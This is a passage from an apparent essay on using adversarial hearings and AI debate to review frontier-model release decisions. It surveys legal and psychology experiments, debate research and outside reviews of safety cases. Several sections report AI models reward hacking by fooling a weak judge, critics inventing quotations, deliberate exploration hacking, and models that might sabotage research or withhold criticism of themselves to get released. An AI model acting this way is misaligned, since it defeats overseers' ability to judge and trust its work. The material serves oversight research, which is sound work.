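| Two opposed advocates | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two opposed advocates | 25–75 | 36–64 |
| One advocate (first figure) and one neutral investigator | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One advocate (first figure) and one neutral investigator | 25–75 | 33–67 |
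| One advocate (first figure) and one neutral investigator | 75–25 | 88–12 |

The 36–64 figure comes mostly from the difference in effort. The advocate on the weak side bought 27.5 facts on average, and a quarter of them, about 6.9, were helpful. The advocate on the strong side bought 17, and three quarters of them, about 12.8, were helpful. If each advocate presents only the helpful facts, the weak side supplies 6.9 of the 19.7 facts presented, or 35%.

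Pairing one advocate with one neutral investigator resembles current release reviews at companies, where one team wants to launch and the reviewers have no assigned side. In the experiment, this pairing made balanced evidence look 60–40 in the advocate's favour, and adding an opposing advocate corrected the bias. But when the evidence was lopsided, two advocates made the weaker case look stronger than it was. Lind and colleagues saw some value in this because the first facts found may be unrepresentative. If those facts are representative, however, the judge underestimates the stronger side.

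A judge who knew how much each side had searched could correct for this. For example, a judge who learns that the weak side found seven helpful facts among 27 or 28 can work out that about a quarter were helpful. In a release decision, both sides should therefore disclose how many tests they ran, along with the results that favor them.

The number of different facts that reached the judge was about the same under every arrangement, between 18 and 20. Diamond and Zeisel also doubted that real lawyers would search hardest in their weakest cases. The students had only one case each, but a busy lawyer might settle a bad case and spend the time on a better one. An employee assigned to criticise five launches in a month might likewise give up on the models that look safest, where an extra search could correct a false first impression.

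### Witnesses who talk to an advocate first

Damaska had proposed a better test, in which witnesses would watch a film of an event and then testify, so that researchers could compare the judge's findings with what had happened. Sheppard and Vidmar (1980) ran a similar test in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*. Psychology undergraduates, 52 in the first study and 51 in the second, watched a filmed fight. Other students, playing either adversary or neutral lawyers, interviewed these witnesses, who testified a week after the fight.

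In both studies, witnesses who had talked to an adversary lawyer slanted their testimony towards that lawyer's client. The slant then affected how people who hadn't seen the film understood the facts and whom they held responsible. The slant depended heavily on the lawyer's personality, and lawyers who scored low on Machiavellianism, a measure of willingness to manipulate others, often got testimony that hurt their own clients. Sheppard and Vidmar expected trained lawyers to be more persuasive than students, though they noted that real courts may have safeguards that their simulation lacked.

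This is a bigger problem for incident decisions than for release decisions. Talking with an advocate could alter an engineer's memory of why a warning went unanswered, though not the contents of a log file. A neutral investigator could record the engineers' accounts before either side speaks to them. The advocates could then argue about what those accounts mean.

### Who holds the information

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues compared the two procedures more completely in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000). In their experiment, one party deserved to lose, and a hidden fact would show it. Under the adversarial rules, the two parties controlled the questioning while a referee listened and then decided. Under the inquisitorial rules, the referee investigated and the parties were only witnesses.

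The inquisitorial referee uncovered the damaging fact more often and decided more accurately when only the undeserving party knew about it, but the adversarial procedure did better if the deserving party had a clue about it.

The first situation is like that of a developer with a bad test result that nobody outside has heard of. An opponent who doesn't know the test exists won't ask about it, so someone with the power to question everybody has a better chance of finding it. The second is more like the GPT-4o launch, where the testers' unease would have given an opponent something to ask about. This suggests using an investigator first and bringing in advocates once there is something to argue about, or giving the advocates enough access to find their own clues.

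Shin's theory predicts that when the decisive fact stays hidden, an adversarial judge will still do well by ruling against the side that should have had proof. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that their referees didn't reason this way. Adversarial referees were more likely than inquisitorial ones to divide the money equally. In a 2004 article, Block and Parker reported that the inquisitorial referees were more accurate in these cases.

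That weakens one of the better theoretical arguments for adversarial procedure. A company could avoid the problem by writing the burden of proof into its rules, so that a panel doesn't have to work out what a developer's silence means. It should also watch for panels that compromise between the two sides. Releasing a model to a few customers may be a sensible response to uncertainty, but a panel might also choose it just to give each side something.

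### When the judge can't follow the argument

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, gave 324 students two-choice problems from the SAT, the American college admission test, with 60 seconds for each. The students won 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. In most conditions, two other participants saw the correct answer and then told the group which choice to pick. One of these "experts" earned money whenever a listener got the problem right, and the other whenever a listener got it wrong. The listeners, who acted as judges, knew this but didn't know which expert was which.

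In the basic version of this contest, the listeners earned somewhat more than people working alone, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The benefit came mainly when both experts recommended the same answer. The listeners tended to believe that answer, and it was nearly always correct, since both experts gave the same false answer only twice. A release panel could apply this with little effort by asking both sides to sign a list of the facts they agree on.

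*Competition in the Courtroom*, a second paper by Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), separated easy problems from hard ones, which fewer than half of the people working alone had answered correctly. The table gives its estimates of average earnings per problem. One estimate exceeds the 50-cent maximum because it comes from a statistical model.

| Help available | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
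| None | 29 cents | 2 cents |
| Two opposed experts | 25 cents | 13 cents |
| Opposed experts who exchange reasons | 45 cents | 12 cents |
| Opposed experts, $1 penalty for lying | 44 cents | 36 cents |
| Opposed experts, $15 penalty for lying | 53 cents | 40 cents |
| Opposed experts, every statement verified | 45 cents | 38 cents |
| Opposed experts, 50% chance of verification | 50 cents | −9 cents |

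Of these, the exchange of reasons is the most like a hearing. The experts had three turns each to explain their answers and attack each other's. The expert who gained from the listeners' mistakes lied every time, yet on easy problems the listeners learned a lot, presumably because they could recognise bad reasons. On hard problems, the debate helped them no more than the experts' recommendations alone. Boudreau and McCubbins suspected that the reasons were too difficult to follow or that the exchanges turned into accusations of lying.

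If everyone answered every problem, 12 cents would correspond to about 62% correct and 36 cents to 86%. So a $1 fine for lying helped far more on hard problems than a debate did, even though a lying expert could earn up to $5.50 by fooling a group of 11. The fine also closed most of the gap between people with high and low maths scores.

The estimates for single conditions are probably noisy. When the experimenters checked the experts' statements half the time, listeners lost money on the hard problems. Adding a $1 fine for experts caught lying raised listeners' earnings on those problems to 43 cents, but a $2 fine raised them only to 14 cents, and it is hard to see why a larger fine would work so much worse. The overall advantage of penalties is more credible because fines of $1, $5 and $15 all helped.

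Disputes about frontier models look more like the hard problems. The fines would be hard to copy because the experimenters knew the right answers, while nobody knows for certain whether a new model is safe. A company can still punish false statements about things it can check, such as how many tests a team ran or whether it left out the failures.

In studies of mock jurors, cross-examination doesn't seem to make jurors better at noticing flaws in a scientific study, according to *Expert Evidence*, a review of research on expert testimony. Experts hired to criticise a flawed study do find the flaws, but their testimony seems to make jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general without helping them tell good research from bad. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reaches a slightly more positive conclusion, that cross-examination and opposing experts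 help jurors only sometimes. In a release decision, general scepticism would block safe models as well as some unsafe ones.

### Fairness is a separate question

The experiments in Thibaut and Walker's book also measured how fair people thought the procedures were, and people rated the adversary version much fairer. In one, participants stood trial over a fictional case of business espionage, and both they and the observers preferred the adversary trial. Students in the United States, Britain, France and Germany all chose it over the alternatives, although French and German courts work differently. In *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (2014), Justin Sevier found that people tend to associate adversarial procedure with justice and inquisitorial procedure with truth.

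Diamond and Zeisel were impressed by the French and German results but warned against using the experiments to rank real legal systems. The participants were college students, and the inquisitorial trials were sometimes close to parody. In real European courts, lawyers for both sides propose evidence and can question witnesses after the judge has finished.

Perceived fairness has some value of its own, since employees who objected to a launch may accept the decision more readily if somebody argued their case properly. But hearings could make staff happier with release decisions without reducing the number of mistakes, so a company would need to measure mistakes separately.

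### Experts who take a side

An advocate's role can change what people believe as well as what they say. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to rate the same offenders from the same case files, using two standard tools for judging risk. They deceived some into thinking the prosecution had hired them and others into thinking the defence had.

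Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, which puts about 80% of the prosecution's experts above the average defence expert if scores follow a bell curve. The gap was wider on the tool that required more personal judgement than on the one that mostly counted facts from the offender's record. Not every case showed a large effect, so some experts probably resisted it.

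Murrie's experiment assigned experts to sides at random, so a difference between the two sides' experts could come only from their belief about who had hired them. In real trials, lawyers choose experts who already agree with them, so selection alone might explain such a difference. *Bias and expert testimony of mental health professionals in adversarial proceedings*, an earlier, preliminary study by Otto, also gave some support to the idea that experts shift their testimony towards the side that retains them. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that the problem extends to everyone with an adversarial role, and that it distorts how they interpret evidence as well as their final judgements.

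Suppose a company asks its appointed critic to read 200 transcripts and count the ones in which a model deceived the user. The critic may count 30 where a member of the release team would count 15, even if both are honest. It would be better to let the two sides choose which situations to test and have other people score the transcripts without knowing which side submitted them. The scoring rules should also leave as little as possible to judgement.

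Courts could similarly hide the client from the expert. An intermediary would pick a qualified expert, who would review the case without knowing which side had asked. In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial, and the jurors found blinded experts more credible. This doesn't show that blinded experts are more often right, but it gives a party with a good case a reason to accept blinding.

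### Appointed critics

Most companies that want an internal opponent will appoint a critic rather than hold a trial. Management researchers call this devil's advocacy. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared it with two other ways for a group to make a business decision. In the devil's advocacy groups, some members proposed a plan and others attacked it. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the opponents also had to build a rival plan from opposing assumptions. The remaining groups talked until they reached a consensus.

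Both forms of organised conflict led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was the best at bringing out sound assumptions. But people in the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more fully and were keener to keep working together. In Thibaut and Walker's trials, by contrast, people liked the adversary version. Defendants may welcome an advocate more than teams welcome a critic they have to keep working with.

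Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged advice from an expert. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. Devil's advocacy is therefore the sensible place for an AI company to start, since a critic who only has to find flaws needs less time than one who must also design a different launch plan.

In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, appointed critics were less effective than sincere ones. In one experiment, groups discussed a problem with either a sincere dissenter from the majority view or a devil's advocate whom the experimenters had openly assigned to disagree. The sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better solutions. In related work, the devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of further reasons for the view they already held.

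The likely explanation is that listeners know why an appointed critic disagrees. They can treat the objections as part of the exercise, and they know that no answer will change the critic's mind because the critic is only doing a job. A sincere dissenter risks being disliked for no obvious benefit, which suggests that the objection may have merit. Nemeth and colleagues also tried a devil's advocate who was known to believe the assigned position, but that didn't work as well as sincere dissent either. Picking an employee who already has doubts may therefore not solve the problem if everyone knows the employee was told to object.

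These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared an appointed critic with no critic, whereas Nemeth compared an appointed critic with a sincere dissenter. Her experiments also measured how people thought more than whether they reached a known correct answer. The GPT-4o testers were sincere dissenters and OpenAI launched anyway, so sincerity doesn't guarantee that decision-makers will listen. It might help to have an appointed critic collect employees' existing doubts and present them in their original wording, with names if the employees agree. The panel would then hear sincere objections, and the critic would be responsible for making sure somebody answered them.

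### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, first proposed an institution for scientific judgement in 1967. In 1976 a presidential advisory task force that he chaired published *The Science Court Experiment*, a plan for testing adversary procedure in technical disputes. The procedure was meant for cases where the government had to act while scientists publicly disagreed about the facts.

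Scientists on each side would present evidence and question each other's experts at a public hearing run by a neutral referee. The judges would be established scientists from neighbouring fields who could follow the argument but had no stake in the dispute. After the hearing, the judges would list the points on which the two sides agreed, rule on the disputed statements of fact and perhaps suggest research to settle what remained. They would not recommend policy, which elected officials would continue to decide.

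Several parts of this design fit the experiments well. The list of agreed points gives the judges the same clue that helped Boudreau and McCubbins's listeners. Judges from neighbouring fields should also cope better with hard arguments than a jury would. For an AI release, the panel might include specialists in computer security or aviation safety who don't work for an AI company. They would need time, but not years, to learn how language models are tested.

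Hardly anyone tried to hold a science court. The best-known attempt was in Minnesota in 1977. Farmers were protesting against a high-voltage power line across their land, and Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court to examine its effects on health. The farmers also wanted the court to consider whether the line was needed and whether the utilities should be able to take their land for it, but the utilities wanted to keep to the scientific questions. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the court never sat.

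A voluntary court has this problem whenever one side benefits from delay or doubt. A company can avoid it for its own releases by making the hearing compulsory, but an outside group cannot force the company to take part. The Minnesota farmers also had good reason to be suspicious. If the court had found no danger to health, officials could have presented the finding as a reason to build the line, even though it would have had no bearing on whether taking the land was fair.

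Critics of the proposal, including the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, argued that facts and values can't be separated as neatly as Kantrowitz hoped. People who seem to disagree about a health risk may actually disagree about who should bear it. Choosing the question is also partly political. Given the same evidence, a hearing could ask whether anyone has shown that the line causes illness or whether anyone has shown that it doesn't, and that choice determines which side has the burden of proof.

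The distinction is still useful, although the objection is right about many disputes. A panel can find that a coding model deleted files by mistake in 3 of 1,000 test runs without deciding whether that is acceptable. But somebody had to choose the 1,000 tasks, and routine office work will give a different rate from tasks in which the model controls a company's backups. The two sides would therefore need to argue about the choice of tasks before anyone runs the tests.

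## Debate between AI models as help for a judge

When Boudreau and McCubbins had opposed experts argue over hard maths problems, listeners learned no more than they had from the experts' recommendations alone. A release panel will often face harder questions than those. Since 2018, AI researchers have been developing a possible solution in which two AI models argue and keep narrowing the dispute until a judge with much less knowledge can settle it.

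Debate works best when the debaters can quote a document that the judge hasn't read. It works less well, and sometimes not at all, when the judge already has all the evidence but finds it hard to evaluate. Release decisions involve both kinds of difficulty.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two models see a question, each give an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The game is a training method. A model rewarded for winning debates should learn to give honest answers, and after training it can answer without a debate. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

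Suppose a release team claims in its safety case that a monitor is reliable because it caught 98% of planted attacks, and that the judge is a company director who can't read code. One model defends the claim. The other objects that the monitor reads only the first 2,000 lines of a file, so it would miss an attack further down. The defender replies that none of the company's files is that long, and the critic names a build script of 3,100 lines. The director can open the file and look at the line count. The critic has won that point, and the director didn't need to understand the monitor or read any other file. (A sensible panel would still ask how much one long script matters.)

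In the debate about monitors, each of the two models chose its best reply, so they followed a single path through a large tree of possible arguments without covering them all. If both debaters are strong, the result of that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn something about which of two professionals is better by watching them play one game of Go.

Debate can greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. If a model claims to know the result of a million-step calculation, its opponent can say which half contains the mistake, then which quarter, and so on. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step (2²⁰ is about 1.05 million), and the judge needs to check only that step. Irving and his co-authors expressed this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can only check a proposed answer can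 handle the class NP. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, the same judge can handle PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Real debaters aren't perfect and human judges make mistakes, so the theorem is only an analogy for what people can do.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

The early experiments used human debaters or models much weaker than today's. Most used the same set of hard multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words.

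In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for the right answer and for a tempting wrong one. Online workers then answered the questions with 90 seconds to look at the story. Short quotations from the story made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. A follow-up that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes. Judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and 74.8% with only the quotations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

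Those judges could search the story themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the short extracts they chose to reveal. The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. Other judges questioned a single "consultant", who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the average debate revealed just 3.5% of the story. When GPT-4 replaced the people, the figures were 78% and 80%, so debate no longer had an advantage. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations. It was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers, which made its consultancies easier to judge.

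*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results from AI debaters, partly because they had a tool that marked genuine quotations as verified. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. For AI judges the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. The team made the models more persuasive by having them write up to 16 drafts and keeping the most convincing. As a result, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. This is probably the best evidence that debate could keep working as models improve.

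But much of debate's benefit depended on the judge being unable to read the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, tested several kinds of task with AI judges of varying strength. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but on tasks with no hidden text it gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because a consultant who is wrong half the time is presumably a worse adviser than most release teams. A company choosing a procedure needs to know whether debate beats a panel that reads the evidence itself. Results on that comparison from before 2025 are good for tasks with hidden documents and weak for everything else.

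### Beliefs, rhetoric and newer models

Judges have no prior opinions about an obscure science-fiction story, but a release panel that has approved five models in a row may have some about the sixth. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a subject where judges did have prior opinions, disputed claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, and gave the AI advisers scientific sources to cite. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at about 60%. Mainstream judges gained the most. They were talked out of a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller and could have been due to chance.

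The judges' confidence was less impressive. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335. Someone who answered "50%" every time would score 0.25, so debate judges' confidence was only slightly informative, and consultancy judges would have scored better by always answering "50%". Michael and colleagues found that judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. A panel that requires 99% certainty before a release therefore shouldn't rely on how certain its members feel.

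Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, dropped the hidden text and used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Their questions concerned unfamiliar technology, and about half the human judges in each condition started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so more than half of that gain only brought accuracy up to chance.

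| Experiment | What the judge lacked | Without arguments | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Time to read the story | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | about 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | The story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
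| Rahman and colleagues, human judges | The scientific sources | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | Expert knowledge | 41% (debate group), 51% (adviser group) | 49% | 58% |

Voting helped more than discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges talk to each other afterwards added nothing. A release panel could copy this with little effort by having members write down their verdicts before anyone speaks.

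AI judges did worse. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a drop that just missed statistical significance), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When a judge is already right most of the time, a clever argument for the wrong side has more correct answers to overturn.

A debater's style can also sway judges, regardless of the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about detective stories in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing designed to leave a lasting impression. Judges moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The study used only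 manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less distorted. However, a debater trying hard to win would also select tactics that sway judges.

### When the critic knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a form of debate that doesn't force either side to defend a falsehood, which would be a strange requirement in a safety case review. One model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, and a critic was free to agree with it. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the answer, then judged whether the answer was right. On three of five model pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points over hearing only the proposer, though on one of those three the gain was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. The score gives equal weight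 to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from the judge approving fewer wrong answers, the error a release panel most wants to avoid.

The other two pairings gained nothing. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes. Once a critic had spoken, the judge checked less of the work itself and summarised the objection as one more opinion. This suggests that, before relying on its critics or its panel, a company should test whether the critics find flaws that the panel misses and whether the panel checks what the critics tell it. Elasky and colleagues regard their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

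Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. This is encouraging for OpenAI's dissent report, although these critics had not been trained to win.

### Training models to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model by rewarding it for maths solutions that a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted as correct. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions included remarks written as if they came from the judge or a critic. When the same model also had to play a critic who won if the judge rejected the solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model that learned from the correct answers.

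The rise in accuracy was small, but it lasted, which matters more. However, the critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, until the researchers limited it to 150 words or fewer. Kenton and colleagues think critics will do this unless someone restrains them. They told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode the instruction and those critics started nitpicking too. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions improved while the critic won with spurious objections.

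With a weaker judge, the trained critic invented quotations and the judge believed it. Giving the other side a rebuttal recovered most of the lost accuracy. So a right of reply may be valuable when the critic is dishonest or the judge is weak, and unnecessary otherwise. Since a company can't be sure in advance whether it will need one, OpenAI's rule that the training team must answer the dissent report is a sensible precaution. A page limit and automatic checking of quotations would also be sensible.

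### Obfuscated arguments

A lie is easy to refute only if someone can find it. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater breaks a simple question into many difficult claims, one of which is false, but neither debater can tell which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't point to the error, which looks like defeat under the 2018 rules. Such arguments arose unplanned in earlier experiments with human debaters.

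A safety case for a frontier model could easily contain 300 claims about training data, monitors and test results, and a critic who is sure the model is dangerous might still be unable to identify which claim is faulty.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the critic needn't find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, only states how probable each claim is. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither model can locate the flaw, the prover can't show that the estimator's doubts are unreasonable, and the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average with computing effort comparable to the prover's.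 An honest prover can also win if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims don't overturn the conclusion.

The stability condition rules out many safety cases, including some that are correct. Suppose a safety case depends on 20 independent claims that must all be true. If each is 99% probable, the conclusion is 82% probable (0.99²⁰), but if the estimator puts each at 95%, the result drops to 36%. Nobody can reliably tell 99% from 95% for a claim like "the testers tried hard enough", so the prover loses even if it is right. A case built on three independent safeguards, any one of which would be enough, is much more stable. Lowering each safeguard's probability of working from 90% to 86% lowers the probability of the conclusion only from 99.9% to 99.7%. In practice safeguards often fail together, so a developer would first have to show that they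 are independent.

In effect, the new rules put the burden of proof on the developer. They will reject some sound safety cases, which is the right trade-off if a false approval does more damage than a false rejection. The guarantee should also be treated with caution, because an earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that broke its main theorem. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the mistake. The protocol has a proof, but no experiment on the scale of those above has tested it yet.

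### A safety case that relies on debate

In a release decision, a panel could hear a debate between AI models, or the developer could argue that its model is trustworthy because it learned through debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out the second option in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

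Their example is a model that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. One copy answers staff questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends back something like a research paper, and then has its environment reset. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training continued until neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
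2. At that point, the model makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if a model deliberately avoids a winning strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, it might never use a certain counter-argument, to keep people from learning it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. The second claim needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, and they rely on prover-estimator debate for this. It also needs human judges who usually reward correct answers, so they exclude questions of value. They don't think a developer could make a strong case this way yet.

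The 2026 training results do little to change that. Kenton and colleagues saw play stabilize after about 40% of training, which is mildly encouraging for the first claim. But their critics ended up nitpicking, and the best solver was still wrong on a quarter of the problems. Some of those problems were beyond its ability, since a model trained on the correct answers did only slightly better. The second claim still requires a known and low error rate, which would be much harder to measure on open-ended research.

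The fourth claim limits the argument to low-stakes uses. To judge the stakes, a developer multiplies the most damage one decision could do by the number of decisions the model makes before it can be retrained, and compares the product with everything at risk. An isolated research assistant might qualify as low-stakes, but a model with public weights can't, because the developer can't retrain the copies. The sketch is therefore more helpful for internal use than for most public releases.

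### CourtGuard

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) uses debate to decide a much smaller question, whether a single AI response breaks a written policy. The system looks up the relevant passages of the policy and gives them to two AI agents. The attacker argues that the response breaks the policy or could cause real harm. The defender argues that it complies, that an exemption applies, or that the information is easy to find anyway. After two rounds, a third agent scores the policy threat and the practical threat, each from 1 to 3. The response is rated safe if the total is 2 or 3, borderline if it is 4, and unsafe if it is 5 or 6.

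CourtGuard averaged 87% accuracy over eight test sets when it ran on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. The same model scored 85% when it reasoned alone and 86% when several copies voted. On Llama-3-70B, another open model, CourtGuard and the model reasoning alone both scored 86%. Debate between the agents therefore added about two points at most, and even that may be noise because some of the test sets had fewer than 200 items.

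The system's ability to apply a different policy without retraining is more interesting. Given a Wikipedia policy in place of the safety policy, it identified vandalism with 90% accuracy on 100 edits. A company deciding on a rollback could use something similar to sort thousands of complaints, with the cited clause attached to each verdict so that staff can check it. In an incident review, the same tool could identify which of a model's outputs broke the rules, but it couldn't assess whether the rules were good enough.

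### How far the results transfer

A release file does resemble the hidden story in that nobody on the panel will read all 4,000 test transcripts, so a debater can help by quoting the few that matter. Debate should help with questions whose answers are somewhere in the file, such as whether any launch test measured sycophancy or how often the monitor crashed. The company can verify the quotations automatically, as Khan and colleagues did.

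A quotation can't settle whether the model will behave safely with millions of customers, because that is a prediction. Both sides would be arguing from the same incomplete evidence. The closest experiments had no hidden text, and their gains were small or depended on an unusually good critic. A panel could hold debates on the factual questions first, then use the answers in its own judgement about the risk.

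The difference in accuracy has a large effect on which models are released. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one model in five is unsafe, and that the panel is equally accurate on safe and unsafe models. At 88% accuracy, the best human result with a hidden story, about 3% of the models it approves are unsafe. At 57.6%, the result on unfamiliar technology, about 16% are unsafe, compared with 20% if every model were released, and the panel also blocks 42% of the safe ones.

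Nobody can say which of these a real panel resembles, because there are no known correct answers to check its release decisions against. A company could roughly estimate the panel's error rate by building some models with deliberate flaws, writing equally confident safety cases for flawed and sound models, and counting the panel's mistakes. The estimate would probably be too low, because at least one person already knows how to describe a planted flaw, but it would still be far better than having none.

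### When the advocate is the model under review

The best-informed AI critic of a new model may be the model itself. The 2018 proposal assumed two equally capable debaters, and Kenton and colleagues used one set of weights for both roles. This works if each debater pursues only reward. But a release hearing is held because somebody suspects that the model might have another goal, such as being released, and a copy with that goal might hold back its criticism.

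Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of this by telling the models to mislead. At first, the misleading critic missed blatant errors and conceded to plainly faulty maths. Training on wins and losses then taught the solver to ignore its instructions, but with a weak judge the critic kept inventing errors. A release hearing happens once, so there is no chance to correct a debater over thousands of rounds. The panel would see something like the critic's early behaviour, and might take its concessions as evidence in the model's favour. The experiment also did not cover a model whose bad aims came from its own training, which could be harder to override than a line in a prompt.

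Even a well-meaning copy would share the original's blind spots. If a model misses dangerous code, a second copy probably will too, so their agreement adds very little evidence that the code is safe. A model from another company is more independent but has less information about the system. An older model that the developer trusts more may be too weak to help, since Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from critics that were no better than the judge. Using two or three critics from different developers might help, if the company lets a competitor's model read its logs.

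Asking the model under review to argue against its own release would still be worthwhile. If it points to a log entry that shows a failure, the panel can check the entry, so the model's motives don't matter. If it reports no problems, the panel learns almost nothing, because a flawless honest model and a flawed dishonest one could give the same answer. A company can therefore use the model as a source of leads, but should rely on a different advocate's word when no problems turn up.

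## Outside critics of safety cases at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Human critics from outside a company can also attack its safety case. Since 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had three of its written arguments about risk reviewed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In April 2026, a separate group published a critique of an argument by the AI laboratory Google DeepMind.

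These critics were independent reviewers rather than advocates, so they were free to agree with the developer, and METR did each time. They found mistakes, and Anthropic corrected several. But every review came out after the model's release, and no reviewer had the power to block a release.

### One objection from start to finish

A critic can raise a defeater against a safety case's main claim, its evidence or the argument that connects the two. The developer can then supply more evidence, narrow the claim or accept that some doubt remains.

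METR and Anthropic went through the whole sequence in early 2026 over Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic claimed that training had given the model no significant incentive to develop dangerous goals. It argued that a model is unlikely to learn to seek power if its training tasks don't reward it for doing so, and cited an AI scan of those tasks as evidence. METR objected that Anthropic had said too little about the scan. Anthropic then privately shared more results and disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, though a basic human check suggested that these were no more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

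### The Nimrod and Assurance 2.0

People who write a safety case for their own product tend to look for evidence that it is safe. The best-known example is the safety case that BAE Systems drew up for the Nimrod, an aircraft it made for the Royal Air Force. Shortly afterwards, in September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe anyway.

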